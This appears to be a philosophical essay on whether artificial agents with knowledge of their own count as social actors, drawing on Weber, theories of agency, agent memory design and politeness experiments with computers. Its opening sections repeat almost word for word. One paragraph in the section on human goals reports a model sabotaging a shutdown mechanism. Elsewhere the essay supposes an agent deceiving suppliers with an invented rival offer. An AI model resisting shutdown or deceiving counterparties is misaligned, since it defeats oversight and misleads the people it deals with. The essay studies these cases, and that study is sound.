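# Whether artificial agents with knowledge of their own are social actors

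## What is a social actor, and why ask whether a machine is one?

A social actor is a participant in social life that others credit with actions of its own. Someone who makes a promise or refuses a price over the telephone is a social actor, but the telephone is not. Theories differ on what qualifies something as a social actor, but for a long time the differences mattered little because nearly every candidate was a human being or a group of human beings. Artificial agents are a new kind of candidate. They are made systems that take in information, select actions and carry them out without step-by-step human direction. Such systems already write software, make financial trades and drive cars.

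An artificial agent that buys supplies for a clinic, for example, has learned over two years of orders which suppliers deliver late and which lower their price when pressed. Nobody wrote these facts down for it, the clinic's manager has never noticed them, and a fresh copy of the same software in the clinic next door would lack them. That gives some reason to call the knowledge the agent's own. When the agent orders gloves a week early from a slow supplier, or holds out for a discount from one that usually gives in, is the agent acting towards those suppliers, or is the clinic acting and using the agent as a tool?

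The question falls partly within social ontology, the study of what kinds of things make up the social world and what their existence depends on. A banknote, for example, is money only because people accept it as money. Social ontologists ask what that acceptance consists of, and they ask similar questions about companies, marriages and states. If some artificial agents are social actors, then society's participants include more than people and their groups.

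It also concerns the normative order, meaning the norms in force in a society, along with who may make them, whom they bind and who answers for breaches. The clinic's purchases are subject to contract law, its own spending rules and the trade's unwritten expectations, such as that buyers won't invent a rival offer to push a price down. If the agent invents one, somebody seems to have broken a norm, and the supplier will want to know who.

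*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) revisits Steve Woolgar's 1985 call for a sociology that would study intelligent machines themselves and so challenge the idea that the social is distinctly human. Researchers mostly pursued the other half of his programme, studying the people who build AI. Interest in studying the machines themselves has returned with large language models, the text-producing systems on which most current agents run. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of such agents developed shared conventions through repeated interaction. It proposes a field to study those patterns but cautions against anthropomorphising the systems.

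### Weber's definition

Much of the argument starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of social action in the opening chapter of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Behaviour is action when the individual "attaches a subjective meaning to it", which roughly means that he takes himself to be doing something. Action is social when, by virtue of that meaning, the individual takes account of the behaviour of others and adjusts his action accordingly. The others may be absent or unknown. Accepting money as payment is social action, for example, because the person expects that a great many strangers will accept it later.

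Weber's examples show how much this leaves out. If two cyclists collide by accident, the collision resembles a natural event, but their attempt to avoid each other is social action, and so are the insults afterwards. People who all put up umbrellas at the start of a shower are not ordinarily acting socially, because each responds to the rain. Someone who learns a useful technique by watching another person is not acting socially either, because although the other person caused the behaviour, the learner is guided by the technique and not its source. Weber conceded that there is no sharp line in practice between influence and meaningful orientation, but he still thought it essential to distinguish the concepts.

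On Weber's account, machines are not social actors. In *Definition of Sociology*, a selection from the same text, he holds that a machine is intelligible only through the meaning that its production and use have for human action. Apart from those human purposes, there is nothing in it to understand, though much about it may be measurable. He lists the production rate of machines with death rates and rainfall as statistics of processes without meaning. So the manager who sets the purchasing agent to work acts socially towards the suppliers, and the agent is her means of doing so.

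Weber also said that action exists only as the behaviour of individual human beings, which rules out companies. To a sociologist, a company is only the organised acts of particular people, though lawyers may find it indispensable to treat it as a subject of rights and duties. Animals were a harder case for him. He thought that many of them respond to commands, anger and affection in ways that are not purely mechanical, and that a sociology of relations between people and animals was possible in theory, so far as we could understand them. But he saw no reliable way of finding out an animal's state of mind.

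I take the remark about animals to reveal which part of the definition does the work.

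## What is a social actor, and why ask whether a machine is one?

A social actor is a participant in social life that others credit with actions of its own. When someone makes a promise or refuses a price by telephone, others credit the act to the person, not the telephone. Theories differ on what a thing needs in order to count as a social actor, but for a long time the differences mattered little because nearly every candidate was a human being or a group of human beings. Artificial agents are a new kind of candidate. They are systems built to take in information, select actions and carry them out without step-by-step human direction. They already write software, make financial trades and drive cars.

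An artificial agent might buy supplies for a clinic. Over two years of orders, it has learned which suppliers deliver late and which lower their price when pressed. Nobody wrote these facts down for it, the clinic's manager has never noticed them, and a fresh copy of the same software in the clinic next door would lack them, so there is some reason to call the knowledge the agent's own. When the agent orders gloves a week early from a slow supplier, or holds out for a discount from one that tends to give way, is it acting towards those suppliers, or is the clinic acting and using the agent as a tool?

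The question falls partly within social ontology, the study of what kinds of things make up the social world and what their existence depends on. A paper banknote, for example, is money only because people accept it as money. Social ontologists ask what that acceptance consists in, and ask similar questions about companies, marriages and states. If some artificial agents are social actors, then society's participants include more than people and their groups.

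It also concerns the normative order, meaning the norms in force in a society, who may make them, whom they bind and who answers for breaches. When the clinic buys something, it is bound by contract law, its own spending rules and the trade's unwritten expectations, such as not inventing a rival offer to push a price down. If the agent invents one, somebody seems to have broken a norm, and the supplier will want to know who.

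*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) revisits Steve Woolgar's 1985 call for a sociology that would study intelligent machines themselves and so challenge the idea that the social is distinctly human. Researchers mostly took up the other half of Woolgar's programme, the study of the people who build AI. Interest in studying the machines has returned with large language models, the text-producing systems on which most current agents run. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of such agents developed shared conventions through repeated interaction. It proposes a field to study those patterns, but cautions against anthropomorphising the systems.

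### Weber's definition

Much of the argument starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition in the opening chapter of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Behaviour is action when the individual "attaches a subjective meaning to it", which roughly means that the person takes himself to be doing something. Action is social when, because of that meaning, the person takes account of other people's behaviour and adjusts the action accordingly. Those people may be absent or unknown. Accepting money as payment is social action, for example, because the person expects a great many strangers to accept it later.

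Weber's examples show how much this leaves out. An accidental collision between two cyclists resembles a natural event, but their attempt to avoid each other and the insults afterwards are social action. People who all put up umbrellas when a shower starts are not ordinarily acting socially, because each is responding to the rain. The same is true of someone who picks up a useful technique by watching another person. The other person caused the behaviour, but the learner is guided by the technique, not its source. Weber conceded that it is hard to separate influence from meaningful orientation in practice, but he still thought it essential to distinguish the two concepts.

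For Weber, a machine is not a social actor. In *Definition of Sociology*, a selection from the same text, he holds that a machine is intelligible only through the meaning that its production and use have for human action. Apart from those purposes there is nothing in it to understand, though it can still be measured. He lists the production rate of machines with death rates and rainfall as statistics of processes without meaning. On this account, the manager who sets the purchasing agent to work acts socially towards the suppliers, and the agent is her means of doing so.

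Weber goes further, and says that action exists only as the behaviour of individual human beings. That rules out companies as well. To the sociologist, a company is only the organised acts of particular people, though lawyers may need to treat it as having rights and duties. Weber thinks that many animals respond to commands, anger and affection in ways that are not purely mechanical, and he allows that a sociology of relations between people and animals is possible in theory, so far as we can understand them. But he says we have no satisfactory way of finding out an animal's state of mind.

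This hesitation suggests that the definition depends on subjective meaning rather than on being human. If being human were the whole test, a dog would fail it whatever its state of mind. Weber seems to reserve action for humans because he is confident that they attach subjective meaning to what they do. He does not require them to be clearly aware of that meaning, since he says people are half-conscious or unaware of it in most of their actions. He also says that no sharp line separates meaningful action from mere reaction.

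The human-only view still became common ground. Muhle observed in *Social machines?* (2010) that the sociological tradition of Weber, Georg Simmel and George Herbert Mead treats agency as exclusive to humans and classes machines as technical entities. Yolgörmez (2019), in *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change*, objects that "social" and "human" have come to define each other, so a machine cannot count as social whatever it does. This objection is fair against a view that simply defines the social as human, but it is weaker against Alan Wolfe, the sociologist whose 1991 article Yolgörmez criticizes. Wolfe borrowed Mead's distinction between the brain, which processes, and the mind, which makes meaning, and argued that machines lack agency because they cannot interpret ambiguous situations. Evidence could overturn that claim, since it concerns what machines can do. Current language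 models handle a good deal of ambiguity, so Wolfe's evidence is out of date, but it is harder to say whether handling ambiguity amounts to making meaning.

The purchasing agent raises a difficulty for Weber's view. A human buyer who ordered early because she knew a supplier's habits, or who haggled because she expected the other side to give way, would be acting socially in Weber's full sense. The agent's outward behaviour is the same. The clinic's purposes explain why the agent buys gloves, but not why it buys them a week early from this firm, which depends on their past dealings. A Weberian can reply that this history is one more causal condition, like a worn part that makes an engine run slow. That reply holds unless something in the agent counts as meaning, and we can't tell whether anything does from outward behaviour alone.

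### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" can make the matter look settled already. Computer scientists commonly apply it to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a thermostat can pass that test. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, start about as low, with a motion-sensitive light switch, and then grade systems by how far they have seven capacities:

- representing the environment, their own state and the behaviours open to them;
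- having goals and directing resources at them;
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
- planning over time and monitoring progress;
- learning from the gap between what they expected and what happened;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room scores low but not zero. An agent scores higher if it has learned from past dealings which films you like and, when you ask for a ticket, checks the listings and reviews and buys one. The clinic's purchasing agent is similar. Nothing on the list mentions an inner life, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that its account of AI agency does not require mental states analogous to those of humans.

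Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by "agent". On the standard conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. The standard theory adds that something is an intentional action if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. If you turn on the light because you want to see, and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as your action only because you turned on the light intentionally. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that AI agents are not known to have mental states of the kind philosophers have discussed, which suggests that they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency.

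How far that conclusion holds depends on what it takes to have a belief. For an instrumentalist such as Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs to a thing when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view poses no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Realists require internal states with the right representational content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. An account of "minimal agency" requires no mental representation, but it does require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, so bacteria qualify and artificial systems, including the purchasing system, do not. Because the standards differ in this way, agency cannot be treated as a single scale with software in the middle.

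Lawyers use the word "agent" differently. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist's agent, a tool that augments our capacity, with the agent in law, who extends the legal personality of a principal, as an employee does when she signs on the clinic's behalf. A vendor therefore establishes very little by calling a product a "purchasing agent". *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) similarly warns software engineers that calling a system "agentic" does not show that it has agency in the philosophical sense.

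### Three claims about machines

Someone who calls a machine a social actor may mean one of three things. The first is that people treat it as one, which is a claim about people. The second is that the machine does in social life whatever a given theory says actors do, which is a claim of social theory, and its truth varies with the theory. The third is the normative claim that the machine ought to have an actor's standing, so that it could hold rights, owe duties, make commitments or answer for breaches. Arguments about machines often move from one of these claims to another, and each move needs a premise that the speaker may not have noticed.

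Muhle analysed a conversation in the virtual world Second Life between a user, Tim, and Makks, a character controlled by software. Makks's replies fitted the preceding sentence but made little sense in the conversation as a whole. Tim began typing the same meaningless word repeatedly, apparently to see whether he would get the same reply each time. After the third time, Makks answered that it would know the word by heart if Tim repeated it once more, and Tim apologised. An apology makes sense only towards someone who expects better treatment. Within a few lines, Tim had treated Makks first as a mechanism and then as an actor, though nothing suggests that the software had changed in between. To conclude that Makks worked as an actor when Tim apologised, we must also assume that treating something as an actor makes it one.

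Some theorists accept a premise of that kind. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) relies on a version of it, holding that AI systems can be analysed as "societal actors" because institutions already treat them as actors. That may be a reasonable place for a policy analysis to begin, but the observation describes the institutions rather than the AI systems. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) recalls an early experiment in which people rated a computer's performance higher in its presence than in its absence. That result likewise describes the people who gave the ratings.

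Even if a machine functions as a social actor, it takes a further premise to show that it deserves the standing of one. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) call widely used language models social actors "in a functional sense". Their criterion, which they trace to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, is that an entity's behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system. This is much less demanding than Weber's criterion, since he held that influence without meaningful orientation is not enough. If a model's answer about a symptom leads someone to put off seeing a doctor, the model has functioned as a social actor in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's sense. It doesn't follow that the patient should be able to hold the model to account, and they say that the label implies neither intentional consciousness nor moral agency. That conclusion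 would need a further premise, such as that whatever steers other people's decisions ought to answer for the results.

We also can't infer that something is a social actor from its having rights and duties. A person can hold that companies ought to have rights and duties because trade would be harder without them, and still agree with Weber that companies never act. Similarly, a legislator could give purchasing agents limited legal standing so that suppliers had something to claim against, while still regarding the agents as tools. Suppliers might ignore the new law and keep dealing with the manager. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, asks whether artificial agents should have rights like those of group agents, and argues that they must meet certain requirements to be recognised. Such requirements supply the missing link between standing and what a thing is like, because they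 state which facts about it are supposed to justify which standing.

### Actors, moral agents, moral concern and legal persons

Being a social actor is easy to confuse with three other statuses. A moral agent can do right or wrong and deserve praise or blame for it. Something owed moral concern has interests that count for their own sake. A legal person is an entity, human or not, to which the law assigns rights or duties in its own name.

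Moral concern, legal standing, responsibility and social action do not always go together. We owe a newborn baby concern, and the law gives it rights, but it cannot do wrong. Most people think they owe a dog some concern too, though the law generally classes it as property. A limited company can own a building and lose a lawsuit, but nobody supposes that the loss hurts it. A four-year-old who tells a visitor to go away is plainly acting towards the visitor, though it will be years before anyone holds her fully responsible for how she treats people.

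Different evidence bears on each status the purchasing agent might have. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience such as pain or pleasure, though they add that very little is understood about it. If they are right, one common reason for owing the agent moral concern does not apply. A legislature could still make it a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies, which feel nothing. Whether it could deserve blame for inventing the rival offer depends on whether it can understand and respond to the norm against lying. Its lack of felt experience would count against its being a social actor only on a theory that requires such experience for action. Weber's phrase "subjective meaning" may or may not imply that requirement.

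## When does an artificial agent have knowledge of its own?

Philosophers and computer scientists have no settled definition of "personalised, autonomous knowledge", but an agent has knowledge of its own only when both adjectives apply. Knowledge is personalised if one agent has it because of its own history and other copies of the same system lack it. It is autonomous if the agent formed it, and can revise it, through its own experience, rather than receiving it from a designer, owner or user. If a clinic manager types the alarm code into her purchasing agent, that knowledge is personalised because other copies of the agent don't have the code, but it isn't autonomous because she supplied it. A chess program that learned its openings by playing against itself has autonomous knowledge, but it isn't personalised if every copy sold has the same openings.

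### A working definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts (what it takes in from its surroundings). Their examples include the female sphex wasp, which drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside while she checks the burrow, and then drags it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she goes back to the dragging step, and she will do this dozens of times without changing the plan. A purchasing agent that kept ordering gloves a week early for years after the supplier had opened a local warehouse would be little more autonomous than the wasp, even though it had learned the habit from experience. So it matters both where an agent's knowledge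 came from and whether the agent can revise it.

Russell and Norvig apply their test to whole agents, and expect that with enough experience an agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of its prior knowledge. No agent built on a language model comes close to this, since it needs what it learned in training even to read an invoice. It seems better to apply the test to one piece of knowledge at a time. For example, the agent relies on its makers for its English, but on its own percepts to know that a particular firm delivers late.

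We also need to distinguish knowledge from mere stored data. Stehr (2023), in *Social Scientific Knowledge about Knowledge and Information*, defines knowledge as a capacity for social action, or the possibility of setting something in motion. A delivery record is knowledge in this sense if it lets someone order early enough. Stehr separates having knowledge from being able to use it, which may require power or authority. An agent might know which supplier concedes under pressure but be unable to use that knowledge because the manager has forbidden haggling. He also discusses what the economist Friedrich Hayek called local knowledge, the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. In an example Stehr borrows, you know that your neighbour plans to take a cab to the station half an hour before you do, so you can arrange to share the fare. The purchasing agent has learned modest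 facts of this kind.

Stehr deliberately sets aside whether knowledge is true, but we can't do so here. Suppose a supplier was late six times because of a strike, and the agent concludes that the firm is slow. The agent now has a capacity for action, but few people would say it knows the firm is slow. The definition should therefore require that the information be accurate, and not by luck.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi required more for knowledge. As Héder explains in *Knowing your robot*, Polanyi held that all knowing involves the knower's personal participation and commitment, and that we know more than we can tell. He remembered a professor who could not say exactly what to look for in a lung X-ray, although the students who specialised did learn to see it. Polanyi denied that a formal system's operations could be equivalent to a mind's. Héder replies that this confuses the machine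 with a mathematical model of it. He argues that autonomous robots are "tacit knowers", at least on a level with animals, because they coordinate their own behaviour and can put little or none of what they know into words. That is plausible if knowledge is skilled performance, but less so if commitment means being answerable for what one claims. Either way, Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge applies to the purchasing agent, because a note that the glove supplier gives way at the second refusal is useful only to an agent that can already haggle.

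For the purposes of the argument, then, an artificial agent has knowledge of its own if:

- it has accurate information, not accurate merely by luck, that it can use in choosing its actions;
- it got this information from its own dealings, and not from a designer, owner or user;
- it can revise the information if later dealings go differently;
- copies of the system that do not share its history lack the information.

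Nothing in this section requires an artificial agent to understand or feel anything. Readers who think that only a mind can know things may take "knowledge" to mean what would count as knowledge if a person had it.

### Weights, context and memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, distinguishes between information in a language model's weights, in its context and in an external store.

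A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its output for a given input. They hold what the model learned in training, such as English, arithmetic and how people bargain. The agents in our two clinics are copies of one model, so they have the same weights. A purchasing agent didn't learn what its weights hold by working for the clinic, so they are more like an animal's inborn reflexes, which Russell and Norvig compare to the initial knowledge that a designer gives a machine. It would still be odd to call all of this the designer's prior knowledge, since no engineer knows most of what the weights contain.

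The context is the text that the model is working on, including its instructions, the manager's request and any emails it has just read. The model can use a supplier's email immediately, without any change to its weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls the context the most ephemeral place for information and warns that a model may fail to retrieve something even while it is there. Engineers have lengthened contexts from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in early GPT models to more than 200,000. But as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a longer context still doesn't store information from one session to the next.

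An agent usually needs a store outside the model to remember two years of orders. In a typical design, the agent saves notes to a database as it works. When a new task arrives, the software searches for relevant notes and adds them to the context the model reads. Before ordering gloves, for example, the model might read that nine of the last eleven deliveries from one supplier came late.

How far the agent can revise its notes depends on the design. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) describes systems that only log each interaction and others that let the model update its memory. One system, A-Mem, links related memories so that the agent can reorganise them over time. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) include forgetting in the life cycle of memory, alongside construction, maintenance and consolidation. Systems also forget by accident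 when they condense old conversations into summaries, losing details that they can't later recover (*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, 2026).

There is also a case between shared weights and a separate store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes methods that leave the main model unchanged and attach a small module, called an adapter, to hold new information. If the clinic's agent learned about suppliers this way, the knowledge would be in weights that the agent next door lacked. Nobody could read in the adapter that the glove firm is slow, so the knowledge would be closer to Polanyi's tacit knowledge than a written note is. On the working definition, an agent could keep knowledge of its own for years in an adapter or a store, but only briefly in its context.

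### Two copies in two clinics

Suppose the two clinics start on the same day with the same model and empty stores. Two years later, the first clinic's agent orders gloves early and the second's does not, because only the first has dealt with the slow supplier. Their weights are still identical, so the difference must be in their stores. If a technician swapped the stores, each clinic would then have the other's agent.

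Suppose the first clinic opens a branch, and the technician copies the first agent's store for the branch's agent. Another copy of the system now has all the same information. If personalised knowledge had to be exclusive, the first agent would have lost its own, even though nothing in it had changed. That can't be right, so the working definition compares an agent only with copies that do not share its history.

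The branch's agent is a harder case, since it has records of bargaining that took place before anyone switched it on. We could say that its owner gave it the records, as an employer gives a new employee a file, or that one agent has become two with the same past. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list such branching among the difficulties of identifying AI agents. They also note that people who copy an agent must choose whether to copy the weights alone, the instructions as well, or the entire conversation so far. Which description we use matters less as time passes, because the branch's agent will have dealings of its own that confirm or correct the records.

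If the two clinics merge and the technician pools the agents' notes, they may conflict. One agent found that a supplier lowers its prices when pressed, while the other, buying for a smaller clinic, found that it never does. Each note was accurate about the orders its agent had placed. An agent that reads both without knowing which clinic each came from can't rely on either. But if it works out that the supplier gives discounts only on large orders, it will have learned something that neither earlier agent knew.

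Erasing an agent's memory store returns the agent to its initial state, so it keeps its knowledge only as long as somebody lets it. This doesn't show that the agent never had any knowledge, since a person with amnesia once knew what she has forgotten. Still, this kind of control limits what an agent can do with its knowledge. *The Artificial Self* describes an AI negotiating with someone who can roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If the AI pushes back, its opponent can learn from the response and then use it against an earlier version of the AI that has no memory of the exchange.

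### Which unit is the knower?

Knowledge of the glove supplier's habits can't belong to the model, because the same model runs next door without it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model as an abstract function, fixed by its architecture and weights, and an abstract function doesn't perform actions such as ordering gloves.

A running copy is a better candidate, but it may not last long enough. *Where is the Mind?* favours the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. If the purchasing agent starts a new conversation for each order, the clinic has had hundreds of buyers in two years. Each has read notes left by its predecessors, but none learned from repeated dealings that the glove firm is slow. On this view, perhaps no single agent satisfies the working definition.

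Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads", which he calls quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *Where is the Mind?* explains that, on this view, one individual can continue when a different model takes over the conversation. Similar reasoning applies to a store that many conversations use, though this is a further step. The buyer's next order depends on the continuing record, even if the clinic has upgraded the model since the last order.

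The store alone is not the knower either, because it can't order anything. It contains what Stehr calls objectified knowledge, just as a library can contain the history of France without knowing it.

A company is a more serious candidate, and our example may involve two. The clinic owns the records, but another company may hold them, since *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* notes that memory services such as Mem0 and Zep require users' conversations to go to outside servers. Either company could find out from the records that the glove firm is slow, but neither knows it until someone searches them. We often credit a firm with what its staff know, so we could say that the clinic knows because its buyer does, but that presupposes that the buyer knows.

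The best candidate therefore seems to be a model together with the store it reads from and writes to, for as long as the store lasts. We might count agents differently for other purposes. Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI agents through incentives, so they group AI entities by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are both happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing only Anna would not deter the pair, so the law should treat them as one agent. Two purchasing agents could count as one by this standard even if they knew quite different things.

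### From knowledge to actorhood

The argument that such knowledge makes an artificial agent a social actor runs as follows:

1. Some artificial agents keep information from their own dealings and use it in choosing later actions.
2. Some of this information is knowledge.
3. Some of this knowledge is the agent's own, and not its designer's, owner's or user's.
4. Some of these agents act towards others on the basis of such knowledge.
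5. Whatever acts towards others from knowledge of its own is a social actor.
6. Therefore, some artificial agents are social actors.

Premise 1 describes systems that engineers already build, and premises 2 and 3 are plausible under the working definition. Premise 5, the bridging premise, concerns what it takes to be a social actor, so no fact about memory could establish it.

A lift controller can learn when the staff of an office building arrive, and send its lifts to the ground floor at ten to nine. A controller in the next building may learn different hours, and each adjusts if the hours change. Such controllers have knowledge of their own and move people about all day, but hardly anyone would call them social actors.

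A defender of the argument can reply that the controller doesn't act *towards* anyone. It responds to a pattern of traffic, much as Weber's pedestrians respond to the rain, whereas the purchasing agent chooses an offer based on how the supplier will probably respond. This reply is reasonable, but the argument now depends on what "acts towards others" means. If it means only that the agent's choices depend on predicting someone's response, premise 4 is easy to accept, but then a chess program that had studied one opponent's habits would be a social actor by premise 5. If it means acting with Weber's subjective meaning, premise 5 is nearly true by definition, but we can no longer tell from the agent's orders whether premise 4 is true. The argument fails if it uses the first meaning in premise 4 and the second in premise 5.

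### The user's extended mind

A rival to premise 3 is the view that the knowledge belongs to the person using the agent. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Their example was Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook in place of his failing memory. They argued that the notebook's contents are among Otto's beliefs because they do for him what memory does for other people. Ko (2013), in *Role of Philosophy in Multidisciplinary Cooperation*, considers this idea in discussing whether intelligent artefacts can have the status of agents. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the contents of the purchasing agent's store might be among the manager's beliefs, as the notebook's contents are among Otto's.

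Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, apply the idea to AI devices. They describe a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on, rarely questions it and could barely find her way without it. They treat the app as a non-autonomous part of a larger autonomous system. On their view, the driver and the app are one extended agent (A[E]) rather than two collaborating agents (A+E).

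The purchasing agent doesn't fit this description well. Telakivi and colleagues contrast such devices with autonomous systems like delivery robots, and an agent that places orders while the manager is asleep seems more like the robot. It also fails the conditions Clark and Chalmers set to limit what counts as part of a person's mind. The person must use the resource regularly, have easy access to its contents, trust them, and have consciously endorsed them in the past. The manager has never seen the note about the glove firm, and if you asked her whether the firm was slow, she would say she had no idea.

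A defender could drop the condition about endorsement, but then people might have beliefs they had never come across, just because a device they used contained them. A more promising reply is that the store extends the clinic's mind, since the clinic relies on it daily. But this wouldn't show that the clinic alone is acting. Telakivi and colleagues argue that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions. In one of their cases, a man called Reko uses an AI assistant to plan his days until it is effectively making his choices for him. They find it more intuitive to say that the technology prevents Reko from exercising his agency than to count the device as part of the agent.

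The extended-mind view can also support premise 3. If a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs because of what it does for him, an external store might hold the agent's knowledge for the same reason. Anyone who objects that the model merely looks things up has to explain how Otto does more than that. One answer is that Otto had beliefs before he got the notebook, while the model may have none. That may be true, but it bears on whether the model has a mind rather than on who owns the knowledge.

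### Human goals

Even if the knowledge is the agent's own, it may serve only people's purposes. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa distinguishes two kinds of machine autonomy: working without human intervention, and pursuing or even setting goals in an environment. She accepts that machine learning can give a system the second kind, but argues that people still set the overall goals and that any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals of those.

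Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and can learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. To explain this caution, we need to know not only how the software works but also that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction, by contrast, don't come from a designer. Popa allows that AI systems may have minimal agency, for which she doesn't require metabolism, but she says that agents pursue goals of their own only in more advanced forms of agency.

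Popa also questions how independently the software learns. Learning about mental health purely by trial and error might not be safe or effective, so designers may have to constrain the software or give it background information. This is less of a problem for premise 3, which requires only that some of the agent's knowledge be its own. Her point about goals is more damaging to premise 5. The purchasing agent may have discovered for itself that a supplier gives way, but it seeks the discount because the clinic wants one. It isn't obvious why knowledge should make something a social actor if all its purposes come from others.

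One could reply that a human buyer also pursues her employer's goals, and nobody doubts that she is a social actor. Popa could answer that the buyer took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent, and could leave it. The purchasing agent in our example has no apparent reasons of its own. If that difference matters, the bridging premise must require goals of one's own as well as knowledge.

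Arbel and colleagues think AI systems already have such goals. They argue that an AI's objectives emerge from its training, instructions and memories, in a combination that no human fully controls or observes. If so, knowledge of its own could help give an agent its own goals. For instance, a purchasing agent that remembered the manager's praise for big discounts might start to pursue discounts even when this made supplies less reliable.

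Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, as evidence that AI systems act against people's wishes. This doesn't refute Popa, who could call avoiding shutdown a sub-goal of a task that people set. Arbel and colleagues themselves explain that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, since a system can't finish a task once someone has turned it off. A system that kept resisting shutdown when this no longer helped with any task it had been given would be better evidence against her.

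Popa's view has more trouble with goals that nobody intended. She holds that an AI's goal belongs to the people involved in its research, design and approval. But if training or memory produces a goal that none of them wanted, it is hard to see how that goal could be theirs. Popa discusses a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child, and concludes that its designers should have allowed for safety as well as entertainment. That may be right about who is responsible, but people can be responsible for something they didn't want, as when a parent has to pay for a window her child broke on purpose.

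## Do people already treat machines as social actors?

Suppliers have to deal with the clinic's purchasing agent whether or not its goals are its own. They might thank it, lie to it or ask to speak to a human. The claim that people treat machines as social actors is about such behaviour, so psychologists and economists can test it without first deciding what machines know or want.

### The politeness experiment

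The best-known line of research takes its name from *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass, Steuer and Tauber. Its most famous experiment concerned a rule of manners. If a friend asks what you thought of the dinner he cooked, you will probably be kinder than if someone else asks you about it the next day. The researchers wanted to know whether people would show a computer the same consideration. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, describe the procedure:

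1. Each of 22 people sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and asked how much the person already knew about each.
2. The computer then gave the person a test and marked it.
3. Next it displayed a verdict on its own teaching, which was always that it had done a great job.
4. Half the participants rated the computer's performance on that same machine. The other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

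In one experiment, people who evaluated a computer on that same machine rated it more highly than people who evaluated it on a second computer, on 20 of 22 adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Their answers also varied less, as you would expect if they were all being polite. The participants used computers every day, and afterwards they all said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to one. The difference also appeared when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and when the computers spoke. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports the same pattern in two studies of 30 people each, one with text and one with voices.

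Reeves and Nass concluded that people treat machines as social actors automatically. They argue that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so our brains accept whatever seems social as a person unless we make an effort to think otherwise.

One objection is that the participants were being polite to whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking about a programmer, but this is weak evidence, since they also hold that people can't report what drives these responses. Their better reply is that the participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. If they had wanted to spare that person's feelings, they should have been just as polite on the second machine.

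Still, the experiment compares one computer with another, so it can't show how closely our manners towards computers match those towards people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared how people responded to an interviewer they believed was either a human or a computer. People tried harder to defer to the "human" or win it over, and the researchers concluded that the computer did not have equal social status.

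### The replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. In the original, people who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an overall score of 5.6, and people who rated it on a different one gave it 4.5. In the replication, both groups gave it 5.7. Answers given on the same computer also varied no less than answers given on a different one.

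Heyselaar thinks the effect may occur only with new technology. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers to write documents and emails, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. Heyselaar cites other studies that found social responses to devices that were new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, and studies that found none with more familiar technology. But the classification seems fitted to the results, because Heyselaar counts robots as new in a 2016 study that found the effect and as familiar in a 2021 study that did not.

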